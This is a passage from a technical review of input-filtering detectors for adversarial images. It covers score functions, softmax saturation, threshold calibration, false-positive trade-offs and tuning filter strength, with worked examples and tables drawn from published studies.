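Here g_c is the probability of class c and x′ is the filtered image. Suppose a three-class classifier gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), and filtering changes them to (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). The score is 0.70 + 0.68 + 0.02 = 1.40. If filtering changes them only to (0.82, 0.13, 0.05), the score is 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.16. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet detector had a threshold of 1.2128, so only the first result would raise an alarm. That threshold came from using three filters with a particular 1,000-class network, and any other detector needs its own.

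Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so other classes gain any probability that some classes lose. The score is therefore twice the probability that moves, with a maximum of 2 when all of it moves to classes that had none. At a threshold of 1.2128, over 60% of the probability has to move to raise the alarm. An attack that produces the wrong label with modest confidence can stay below the threshold. If filtering turns (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) into (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the label changes but the score is only 1.00.

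*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) instead uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the outputs on an image and its mirror image. The divergence is Σ p · ln(p/q), where p and q are a class's probabilities before and after the transformation. It has no upper limit, and gives 1.17 and 0.03 for the two worked examples above. The paper reports that several other distances, including squared distance, behaved similarly, so the choice may not matter much.

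Gao compares only the five most probable classes in each output, counts a class missing from one list as zero, and divides the total by five. This leaves out any probability that filtering spreads thinly over the other 995 ImageNet classes.

### Why probabilities hide large changes

With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the gap d between their logits:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 2 gives a probability of 88%, a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, and a gap of 20 gives 99.9999998%. If filtering cuts the gap from 20 to 10, the L1 score is 0.00009. If it moves the gap from 2 to −2, less than half as far, the score is 1.52. The difference arises because the probability p saturates, meaning that it changes less per unit of gap as it approaches 100%. Its rate of change is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence, about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.0001 at 99.99%.

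Softmax saturation is a problem for a detector because many attacks produce very confident errors. A filter may undo half of the perturbation's effect on the logits and still leave the wrong label with a probability close to 1. Label change and the L1 distance between the softmax outputs then both miss the attack. The shift is still visible in the logits because the network computes them before the softmax, which shrinks the difference.

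Kim and colleagues found that a median filter shifted one deepfake detector's logit by an average of 31.06 on adversarial images and 0.85 on real ones. When they recomputed the adversarial shift from the probabilities, it was only 0.30. In 32-bit arithmetic, any logit gap above about 17 rounds to a probability of exactly 1, so a system that stores only probabilities cannot recover the original logits.

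When there are several classes, a shift in a single logit may mean nothing, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gap between two classes' logits is a safer measure, but it still counts changes that don't affect the predicted label. A clean image whose gap falls from 20 to 10 keeps its label with 99.995% confidence, yet its shift is larger than that of an attack whose gap moves from 2 to −2. If many clean images behave like this, the threshold has to rise and the detector misses weaker attacks.

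The table shows three scores for the same made-up images. The last column is the change in the logit gap between the top two classes.

| Image | Probabilities before → after | Label changes | L1 score | Shift in logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident attack, undone by the filter | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) → (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) | Yes | 1.40 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary clean image | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) → (0.82, 0.13, 0.05) | No | 0.16 | 0.7 |
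| Hesitant attack, undone by the filter | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) → (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | Yes | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| Clean image near a tie | (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) → (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) | Yes | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Very confident attack, half undone | 0.9999999979 → 0.99995 (two classes) | No | 0.00009 | 10 |

The logit gap does best here, but only because the table has no very confident clean image.

#### Adjusting for classes that are easily confused

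On clean images, the gap between two classes' logits shifts more for some pairs of classes than for others. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) correct for this in *The Odds are Odd*. For an image labelled y and an alternative class z, they measure how far the gap between the two logits moves towards z when they add random noise to the image. They then subtract the average shift for that pair on clean images and divide by the standard deviation of those shifts. The same calculation works if the image is filtered instead.

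Suppose that on clean photographs of huskies, the gap moves towards "wolf" by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. It moves towards "teapot" by only 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A shift of 2.2 towards "wolf" is slightly below average. The same shift towards "teapot" is very suspicious because it is 4 standard deviations above average.

Roth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each ordered pair of predicted and alternative classes, and raise an alarm if the score for any alternative class exceeds its threshold. Ten classes have 90 pairs and 1,000 classes have 999,000. Each clean image helps set the thresholds for all of its class's pairs, but an operator still needs a good number of clean images for each class. False alarms from different pairs add up, so the overall false positive rate is worth checking as well as the rate for each pair.

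### Feature distance

The last layer of a network usually computes the logits from a long list of numbers called features, which summarise the image. A detector can compare these features before and after filtering, instead of comparing the outputs. *RIGID* (2024) compares features to recognise AI-generated images, but it adds slight noise to the image instead of filtering it. It runs both versions through DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, and flags the image if the cosine similarity of the two feature lists falls below a threshold. This method uses no classifier output, so it avoids softmax saturation.

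Feature distance measures something different from a change of answer, as Roth and colleagues' formula for the logit gap makes clear. If φ(x) is the feature list and w_y and w_z are the last layer's weights for classes y and z, then filtering shifts the gap by

(w_z − w_y) · (φ(x′) − φ(x))

Only the part of the feature change along w_z − w_y affects the choice between the two classes, but a feature distance counts changes in every direction. The distance can therefore be large for a clean image whose label is not close to changing, and small for an adversarial image whose features move only slightly but exactly along w_z − w_y.

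Texture is one likely source of false alarms. *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* (2024) compares an image's DINOv2 features before and after a Gaussian blur, and infers that the features change more when the image has more high-frequency content. A sharp photograph of gravel may therefore score higher than a smooth adversarial image.

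*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combines the two kinds of score. Its measure rises when the prediction changes unusually much relative to the features. An image of gravel would change in both, whereas an attack close to a class boundary would mainly change the prediction. The method uses image transformations tuned on clean data, not a fixed filter, so its results do not directly apply to smoothing.

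### Training a small classifier on several shifts

A designer can compute several scores instead of one and train a small classifier on them to separate clean from adversarial images. Kim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to four shifts produced by different filters and had to refit it for each network and source of images. Two of the four weights were negative, so a large shift under those filters counted as evidence against an attack. A rule based only on the largest shift cannot take this into account.

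Gao trained nearest-neighbour, decision-tree, random-forest and support-vector classifiers on just the top-five score. A classifier with one number as input can only divide the range of scores into intervals, so these classifiers offer little improvement over a threshold.

A trained detector needs adversarial images for training, and it can miss attacks unlike those it was trained on. It also gives an informed attacker another model to fool. Bahat and colleagues trained a small neural network on the logits from several transformed copies of an image, but recommended it only for finding the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They kept the plain divergence score for detecting attacks because a simple rule gives an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit.

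### Combining filters by the maximum score

No single filter removes every kind of perturbation, and the operator rarely knows which attack to expect. Xu and colleagues therefore compute the L1 score for each filter and keep the largest:

joint score = max(score₁, score₂, …)

The detector uses the highest score from any filter, on the assumption that whichever filter works against a given attack will produce it. If three filters give an adversarial image scores of 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the maximum is 1.9 and the detector flags the image. The average would be only 0.7, because the two filters that failed lower it.

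The same rule picks the most damaging filter on every clean image. Suppose each of three filters, with its own threshold, raises a false alarm on 5% of clean images. If the false alarms fall on the same images, the combined rate is still 5%. If the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the operator has to raise the thresholds to get back to 5%.

Xu and colleagues' ImageNet detector combined a 2×2 median filter, non-local means, and rounding to 5 bits per colour channel. The thresholds for each used alone were 1.1472, 1.0387 and 0.3528, respectively. The joint threshold was 1.2128, slightly above the median filter's but more than three times the threshold for rounding. A detector using only rounding would catch an attack that scores 0.8 under rounding, but the joint detector would miss it if the other two filters didn't expose it. This probably explains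 why detection of one version of the CW attack fell from 95.7% with rounding alone to 91.5% with all three.

Xu and colleagues suggest giving each filter its own threshold. A simple way is to divide each score by the threshold set for its filter alone, take the largest ratio, and calibrate a final threshold on that ratio. The score of 0.8 from rounding then becomes 2.3, while a score of 0.8 from the median filter becomes 0.7.

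### Setting the threshold from clean images

Xu and colleagues choose a threshold that at most 5% of clean images exceed. With 200 clean images, ten scores may lie above it, so the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. Setting it this way requires no adversarial images and no guess about the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies the same rule to a different score, with a target of 2%.

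The rule controls only false alarms, not how many attacks the detector will catch, although a very high threshold suggests that it will miss many. When Xu and colleagues rounded CIFAR-10 images to 1 bit per channel, the threshold was 1.9997 out of a maximum of 2, which left almost no room for an attack to score higher. For handwritten digits, the same rounding needed a threshold of 0.0005.

The calibration images should resemble the images the detector will process in use. They should include some the classifier gets wrong, because Bahat and colleagues found that outputs on misclassified images vary more under transformation. Leaving these out would make the threshold too low. Using images from the classifier's training set would probably also make it too low, since networks tend to be more confident on them.

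#### How far the real rate can stray from the target

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* describes the rule as ensuring that the false positive rate stays within the target, but this is certain only for the calibration images. Xu and colleagues set their ImageNet threshold using about 450 clean images. With that many, chance alone can put the true rate between about 3% and 7%, even if new images come from the same source. Their detector's measured rate was higher, at 8.33%. With 10,000 calibration images, the range narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%.

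*VoteAlign* (2026) points to two statistical tools for this problem. One is the conformal p-value, which ranks a new image among the clean ones:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of clean calibration images. If 10 of 450 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 11/451, or 2.4%, which is below a 5% target and raises an alarm. This rule keeps the false positive rate at or below the target, averaged over possible calibration sets. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration images.

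The other tool is a binomial confidence limit on a measured rate. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 fresh clean images could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence.

#### Other threshold rules

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, an earlier note by the same team (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), instead chose the threshold that classified the most images correctly in an equal mix of clean and attacked ones. An equal mix gives false alarms less weight than they would have in real traffic. For a 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10, this rule gave a threshold of 0.7423, with false alarms on 20% of clean images. The clean-only rule later gave 1.1296 for the same filter on a better classifier.

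*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes feature squeezing as a baseline, again with a 2×2 median filter and the L1 score, but sets the threshold for a 20% false positive rate. Its detection rates are therefore not comparable with those measured at a 5% false positive rate.

### Running cost

Each filter adds one pass, so a detector with three filters needs four passes per image instead of one. The passes are independent and can run in parallel, which limits the delay but not the total computation. With the maximum rule, the system can stop as soon as one filter's score exceeds the threshold, but this saves little computation in practice because most images are clean and have to go through every filter.

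Liang and colleagues' check took less than a second per image in 2017. Bahat and colleagues say that dropout detection, which looks for disagreement between runs with random parts of the network switched off, uses 30 or 50 passes per image. A detector trained on the network's internal features can take less compute to run than filtering because it needs only the original pass, but someone has to train it first.

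### What to do after an alarm

Rejecting the image is the simplest response and suits systems where a refusal causes little inconvenience, such as a website that can ask for another photograph. Some false alarms may be useful. If filtering behaves like the transformations that Bahat and colleagues tested, clean images that the classifier gets wrong will raise more alarms than those it gets right, so some of the rejected clean images would have been misclassified anyway.

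Sending a flagged image to a person works well for attacks too small to notice, since the person still sees the original object. However, staff can review only a limited number of images. If 100,000 clean images arrive each day and the staff can handle 200 needless reviews, the threshold must keep the false positive rate to 0.2% or less, and the detector will catch fewer attacks than it would with a looser threshold.

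After an alarm, the system can also return the filtered image's label. Among the attacks that Liang and colleagues detected on GoogLeNet, this label was right in 95% of cases for DeepFool and 85% for FGSM at an epsilon of 1/255, with a lower share at 2/255. But if the classifier labelled a clean image correctly and a change of label raised a false alarm, the filtered label must be wrong. This option therefore makes sense only when false alarms are rare or when a refusal would be worse than an error.

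Roth and colleagues choose the label whose standardised shift exceeds its threshold by the most, rather than the most probable class after the change. They do this because the correct class in their noise tests gained probability faster than any other but did not usually become the most probable. A refined version, which needs adversarial images for training, correctly labelled 92.7% of PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images and 96.0% of clean ones.

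## What filtering costs on ordinary images

Replacing the original with the filtered image costs accuracy on clean images, while comparing the two outputs costs false alarms.

### Labelling the filtered image

Xu and colleagues measured the first drawback in 2018, on networks that are small by current standards. The table gives each network's accuracy on clean images and its average accuracy on images from nine to eleven attacks, depending on the dataset. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of incoming images that must be attacks for labelling the filtered copy to prevent as many errors as it causes.

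| Dataset and filter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no filter | 99.43% | 13.00% | |
| MNIST, 2×2 median | 99.28% | 48.10% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 98.95% | 55.30% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, no filter | 94.84% | 2.27% | |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 89.29% | 77.27% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 91.18% | 53.00% | 6.7% |
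| ImageNet, no filter | 69.70% | 2.78% | |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 65.40% | 68.11% | 6.2% |
| ImageNet, 3×3 median | 62.10% | 67.22% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet, non-local means | 65.40% | 57.11% | 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter more than doubled the error rate on clean images, from 5.2% to 10.7%. On ImageNet, the 3×3 window reduced accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points more than the 2×2 window did, and it recovered slightly fewer attacked images overall. It recovered more images attacked with FGSM (33% instead of 22%) and BIM (41% instead of 28%), but fewer for every other attack.

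On ImageNet, the 2×2 median filter lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.3 points and raises it on attacked images by 65.3 points. The break-even share of attacked images is therefore 4.3/(4.3 + 65.3), or 6.2%. Below that share, about one image in 16, the filter adds more errors than it removes. An operator may still use it if the errors an attacker chooses do far more harm than ordinary ones.

The calculation somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. If an image was already mislabelled before the attack, the filter has no correct label to recover. This selection also explains why the median filter appears to do better on attacked ImageNet images (68.11%) than on clean ones (65.40%). Among clean images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, up to 94% keep the right label after filtering,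 so the filter still does much worse on attacked images.

### Why small images lose more

A filter window covers a fixed number of pixels, but objects usually span more pixels in a larger image. A 3×3 window spans 9% of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. Smoothing the photograph as heavily relative to its size would require a 21×21 window.

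The Gaussian filter's frequency formula gives the same result. Suppose a pattern, such as an animal's stripes, repeats eight times across the picture. In a 224-pixel image, its frequency is 8/224, or 0.036 cycles per pixel, and a blur with σ = 1 keeps 98% of its contrast. In a 32-pixel image, its frequency is 0.25 cycles per pixel, and the same blur keeps only 29%. The loss depends on σ divided by the image width, so σ is hard to interpret without the resolution at which the filter runs.

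The table does not isolate this effect. The 2×2 median filter lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet, but the datasets also differ in their networks and in how fine-grained their classes are. MNIST images are even smaller than CIFAR-10's, yet accuracy on them fell very little, probably because digits have strong contrast and differ in overall shape.

Heavier blurs reduce accuracy more. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was about 93% on clean images and about 20% after a Gaussian blur with σ = 2, where guessing would give 10%. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), accuracy on 40×40 pictures of cells hardly changed up to σ = 0.4 but fell rapidly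 from σ = 0.8, so a blur with σ = 1 is not light for images of this size.

### A competition entry that reported no loss

One entry in a 2017 competition seems to contradict these results. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, in which 107 defences faced attacks from other teams. Yerkebulan Berdibekov came fourth with a system that applied a 2×2 median filter to each image, then averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks, meaning networks trained partly on attacked images with their correct labels. These were Inception networks, which typically take images of 299×299 pixels. Berdibekov wrote that median filtering did not harm accuracy on clean images.

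The results reported in support of this claim cover only attacked images. The competition also scored defences only on attacked images, so a defence could lose accuracy on clean images without losing points.

Some results hint that filtering can increase errors. Attacks built against a single ordinary network rarely fooled the combination of four adversarially trained ones, so most of these images were nearly as easy to classify as clean ones. Filtering raised the error on them from 12.5% to 14.4%, and on attacks built against seven ordinary networks from 28.8% to 35.0%. The percentages imply about 160 test images, so the first increase is only three images and the second is ten. But on attacks built against the four adversarially trained networks themselves, filtering cut the error from 100% to 39.4%.

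Even so, the loss of accuracy on clean images may well have been smaller in the competition than the 4.3 points that Xu and colleagues measured on ImageNet. The competition images were larger, and Berdibekov averaged several networks, each larger than the single MobileNet, designed for phones, that Xu and colleagues used. Adversarial training had also already exposed Berdibekov's networks to small pixel changes.

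The choice of test images probably mattered too. The organisers collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This favours photographs that a standard classifier gets right, and leaves out many borderline cases that would be misclassified after filtering. The entry is therefore weak evidence that median filtering does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and it gives no good reason to expect the same result on small images or with a single small network.

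### How current networks cope with blur

Many current classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Many also use general-purpose features learned from hundreds of millions of images. These classifiers tolerate blur fairly well on full-size photographs.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) blurred ImageNet photographs with σ = 4, far more blur than a detector would normally use. ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, still labelled 64.9% of them correctly, and the right label was among its top five guesses for 86.0%.

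Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested two larger transformers. One was a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images. It picks the class whose written name best fits the image. The other was DINOv2 with a simple classifier trained on its features. They used defocus blur, which averages over a disc instead of using bell-curve weights, and the accuracies are averages over kernel settings from 1 to 5.

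| Network | Images | Accuracy without blur | Accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Food101 | 92.0% | 81.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | Food101 | 94.1% | 87.0% |

Both networks lost more on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, than on ImageNet. A likely reason is that dishes often share an outline, such as a heap on a plate, and differ mainly in fine detail.

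Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested a Gaussian filter with σ = 2.5 pixels on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open-source relative of CLIP, and accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Shrinking the images to 64×64 pixels and enlarging them again, which also removes fine detail, lowered accuracy by 3 points. The test had only 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "car", and most of its images were already distorted, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

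*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 0 to 4 points at σ = 2 for models that answer questions about images. The test used 100 images, so a 4-point loss is only four images.

A detector's 2×2 or 3×3 window removes less detail than most of these blurs, so it should reduce accuracy less on the same networks. Architecture alone does not determine how sensitive a network is to distortion. Liu and colleagues found that distortions changed the features of CLIP's transformers less than those of convolutional networks of similar size. But on the 40×40 pictures of cells, transformers lost accuracy fastest as the blur increased, although they were the most accurate networks.

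### Training the classifier on blurred images

Training on some blurred images can recover much of the lost accuracy. When Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues blurred 10% to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy on blurred test images rose to about 90% at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. At σ = 2, it rose from about 20% to above 80%. Blurring a larger share of the training set added little benefit and lowered accuracy on clean images, especially at σ = 1 and σ = 2.

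An existing network can also be adapted to blur. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 (briefly continued its training) on 10,000 blurred photographs. Its accuracy on photographs blurred at σ = 4 rose from 64.9% to 72.5% after training on blur with σ = 1, to 74.4% with σ = 2 and to 75.3% with σ = 4. Accuracy on unblurred photographs changed little or not at all. The improvement did not carry over to images with added random noise, so the training images need the same kind of filter that the detector will use.

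A third approach is to train the network for stability. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to produce more similar features for an image and a distorted copy. They distorted the copies with JPEG compression, but a blur could be used instead. A second term in the objective kept the features of undistorted images close to their original values. With the two terms weighted equally, ImageNet accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 68.4% to 68.0%. Without the second term, it fell to 0.16%. A network trained only for stability can achieve it by giving every image the same features, which makes it useless as a classifier.

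A detector can use a lower alarm threshold if smoothing clean images changes the classifier's answers less often. However, this requires retraining the classifier, which smoothing-based detection otherwise avoids. Retraining may also make attacks coarser and so harder to filter out, as adversarial training may do. None of these three papers tested whether training on blurred images helps or harms attack detection.

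### False alarms when the label comes from the original

With comparison, the ImageNet classifier keeps its 69.70% accuracy instead of falling to 65.40%, and the cost moves to the false alarms.

Xu and colleagues set their thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 5%. On clean images not used to set the thresholds, their combined detectors wrongly flagged 3.98% of MNIST images, 4.93% of CIFAR-10 images and 8.33% of ImageNet images. Each rate was measured on roughly 450 to 550 images. The true ImageNet rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 11%, so an operator aiming for 5% may want to plan for 10% until a larger test gives a more precise estimate.

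The loss of accuracy under a filter is a poor guide to the number of false alarms, because it measures only the net change in correct labels. Suppose a classifier labels 697 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly. Filtering makes 70 of the correct labels wrong, corrects 27 wrong ones and changes another 60 from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls by 4.3 points, from 69.7% to 65.4%, but the label changes on 157 photographs. A detector that flags every change of label would have a false positive rate of 15.7%.

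The thresholds that Xu and colleagues needed show how much filtering can change a classifier's output on clean images. On ImageNet, the 2×2 median's threshold was 1.1472, which means that the filter moved more than 57% of the probability between classes for about one clean photograph in 20. For the 3×3 median, the equivalent of that 57% was 83% on ImageNet, 97% on CIFAR-10 and only 2% on MNIST.

### How many alarms are real

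When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, close to the results above, raises 85 real alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 images, so only 1.7% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share π of the images are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

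πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With one attack in 100 images instead of one in 1,000, the share of alarms that are real rises to 15%. The operator usually cannot choose π, but can lower f by raising the threshold. Xu and colleagues also measured their detectors at stricter settings. On CIFAR-10, cutting the false positive rate from 4.93% to 1.28% lowered the detection rate from 84.5% to 61.9%. On MNIST, the detector caught 78.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.40%. With one attack in 1,000 images, 4.6% of alarms would be real at the stricter CIFAR-10 setting and 16% at the MNIST setting.

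For half the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 85%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085%, or one false alarm per 1,175 clean images. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,500 new clean images with no alarms, several times as many as Xu and colleagues had.

Counting alarms per sender can help when an attacker submits many images. At a false positive rate of 5%, someone who sends 20 clean images has a 64% chance of raising at least one alarm but only about a 0.3% chance of raising five or more. An attacker whose 20 images each have an 85% chance of detection will almost certainly raise at least five. This assumes the alarms are independent, which is doubtful for clean images because one person's photographs tend to resemble each other.

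### Which clean images raise false alarms

Smoothing seems most likely to change the classifier's answer on images it recognises by their texture. Wolff and colleagues tested OpenCLIP on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. When OpenCLIP assigned a picture to one of those two objects, it chose the one matching the shape 60% of the time, rising to 96% after a blur with σ = 2.5. The blur thus switched many answers from the texture's class to the shape's class without any attack. Ordinary photographs seldom contain such a strong conflict between shape and texture, but a lizard on gravel or a patterned cushion shaped like an animal could produce the same switch.

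Filtering can harm small objects for the same reason it harms small images. A bird 30 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph has about as much detail as a CIFAR-10 image, and a 3×3 median filter may delete its beak and legs. The large shapes in the background survive, so the classifier may label the branch instead of the bird. A filter that barely lowers average accuracy can therefore still do badly on aerial photographs or distant traffic signs.

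Ordinary images near a class boundary mainly cause false alarms in detectors that flag any change of label. They are less of a problem for detectors that use the L1 distance between the classifier's output probabilities before and after filtering, because that distance is large only when the classifier is fairly confident of one class before filtering and of another afterwards.

Such a change is possible on more images when the classifier is less confident. The networks used by Xu and colleagues had a mean confidence of 99% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet. The thresholds for the 2×2 median filter rise in the same order (0.0029, 1.1296 and 1.1472), although the datasets also differ in image size and subject matter.

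False alarms concentrate on certain kinds of image, so a detector with an acceptable average false positive rate can still be nearly unusable for some of them. If a tenth of the images are finely textured and 32% of these raise an alarm, against 2% of the rest, the overall rate is still 5%. A user who photographs fabrics would have almost one image in three rejected. The operator can find these groups by measuring the false positive rate separately for each class, image size and source, including images that a website has recompressed. Raising the threshold or weakening the filter for an affected group would reduce its false alarms but also make attacks on those images harder to detect.

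## Choosing the filter and tuning its strength on validation images

A detector's designer usually chooses the filter and its strength by trying several settings on validation images, which are separate from the images used to train the classifier and run the final test. Some validation images are clean, and others have been altered by an attack the designer chose. That choice of attack largely determines how far the tuned detector can be trusted against other attacks.

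### A stronger filter can detect less

Xu and colleagues tried several strengths of each filter, each with its own 5% threshold. The table shows some of the settings, including rounding to fewer bits per colour channel.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 threshold | CIFAR-10 detection rate | ImageNet threshold | ImageNet detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2×2 | 1.13 | 83.6% | 1.15 | 81.6% |
| Median, 3×3 | 1.94 | 48.6% | 1.66 | 74.9% |
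| Non-local means, strength 2 | 0.28 | 48.4% | 0.71 | 61.8% |
| Non-local means, strength 4 | 0.75 | 55.1% | 1.04 | 74.7% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 0.33 | 30.9% | 0.35 | 60.6% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.79 | 44.6% | 0.80 | 66.4% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 1.78 | 40.9% | 1.44 | 75.1% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 2.00 | 2.2% | 1.95 | 29.3% |

On CIFAR-10, enlarging the median window from 2×2 to 3×3 raised the threshold from 1.13 to 1.94 and cut the detection rate from 83.6% to 48.6%. The larger window changes the classifier's output on clean images more, which raises the threshold, so fewer attacks exceed it. For example, if an attack gives the wrong class a probability of 73% and the correct class 27%, the L1 score is only 1.46 even when the filter restores complete confidence in the correct class, which is below the 1.94 threshold. DeepFool images had a mean confidence of about 73%, and their detection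 rate fell from 71.7% to 3.8%.

A filter can also be too weak. Rounding CIFAR-10 images to 4 bits caught more attacks than rounding to 5, although the threshold more than doubled. Detection dropped sharply at 2 bits. On ImageNet the best setting was 3 bits, so the best strength may depend on the dataset.

The number of correct labels a filter restores is a poor guide for choosing its strength. On ImageNet, the 3×3 median restored the correct label on more FGSM images than the 2×2 median did, but it detected fewer of them (26% against 36%) because its threshold was higher. Settings should therefore be compared by their detection rates at the same false positive rate.

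Image size alone doesn't predict the best setting either. *DIGN* (2026) tuned a filter to make classifiers more robust, with one setting for distance between pixels and another for difference in pixel value. On two sets of 32×32 images, distance settings of 5 and 10 worked about equally well. For a set of 64×64 images it chose 3, although scaling the filter with the image would have required a larger value. Accuracy changed little around the best settings, which suggests that a coarse grid of candidates is enough to start with.

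For a detector that adds noise to medical scans, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends choosing the noise strength and the threshold for each model and task, based on whether missed attacks or false alarms matter more.

### How Liang and colleagues tuned their detector

Liang and colleagues divided their images into three parts. They chose the detector's settings on a "training" part, checked them on a validation part and kept a test part for the final results. For MNIST, the parts contained 4,500, 1,000 and 4,500 digits. For ImageNet, they separated whole classes:

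- **Training:** 1,623 photographs of goldfish, pineapples and clocks
- **Validation:** 618 photographs of jellyfish
- **Test:** 1,489 photographs of zebras, pandas and cabs

The ImageNet test therefore used object classes that had not influenced the settings. Tuning always used the FGSM attack at one size per dataset, with an epsilon of 0.2 on MNIST and 1/255 on ImageNet.

#### Rounding levels

The filter first rounds pixel values to a few evenly spaced levels. Liang and colleagues compared different numbers of levels by F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and R is the detection rate (the share of attacks caught). Two levels worked best on digits, with an F1 of 96.4%, and six worked best on photographs, with 88.1%. On photographs, using two levels caught 94% of attacks, but only 58% of the alarms were correct. Using ten levels caught 67% of attacks,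 and 95% of the alarms were correct.

On digits, the detection rate dropped from 93% with four levels to 13% with five. A likely reason is that most pixels in a digit are nearly black or white. With four levels, each interval covers 0.25 of the pixel range, so a black pixel that the attack raises by 0.2 stays in the darkest interval. With five, each interval covers only 0.2, so the same change moves the pixel into the next one.

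By this reasoning, four levels would also fail at an epsilon of 0.3. Yet at the tuning epsilon of 0.2, four levels scored almost the same F1 as two (96.35% against 96.43%). Validation at a single epsilon therefore can't show whether a setting would still work at a larger epsilon.

#### The entropy rule

Since digits and photographs needed different settings, Liang and colleagues let each image's entropy decide:

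H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i, which can take 256 values. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 values equally often has 8 bits. For colour images, the rule averages the entropies of the three channels.

| Entropy | Rounding levels | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | No |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | No |
| Above 5 | 6 | Yes |

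The reasoning is that an attacker has to change a simple image more to fool the classifier, so the detector should round it more coarsely. Blurring such an image could destroy the few details it has. Blur does less damage to detailed images, and rounding alone was less effective on them, with an F1 of 85.8% compared with 95.7% on the other images.

Entropy is only a rough measure of detail because it ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph leaves its entropy unchanged. The attack can also alter the entropy, since moving every pixel up or down by a fixed step can raise it by as much as 1 bit, enough to put the image in a different row of the table.

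#### The mask sweep

For the smoothing step, Liang and colleagues replaced each pixel with the unweighted average of the pixels under a mask shaped like a cross, a diamond or a box. They tested four sizes of each shape on 2,015 high-entropy training images. The last column below is calculated from the other figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Mask | Pixels averaged | Detection rate | Precision | Implied false positive rate |
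|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 cross | 5 | 56% | 91% | 6% |
| 5×5 cross | 9 | 84% | 92% | 7% |
| 7×7 cross | 13 | 90% | 86% | 15% |
| 9×9 cross | 17 | 91% | 80% | 22% |
| 3×3 box | 9 | 74% | 88% | 10% |
| 5×5 box | 25 | 92% | 82% | 20% |
| 7×7 box | 49 | 92% | 74% | 32% |
| 9×9 box | 81 | 93% | 66% | 48% |

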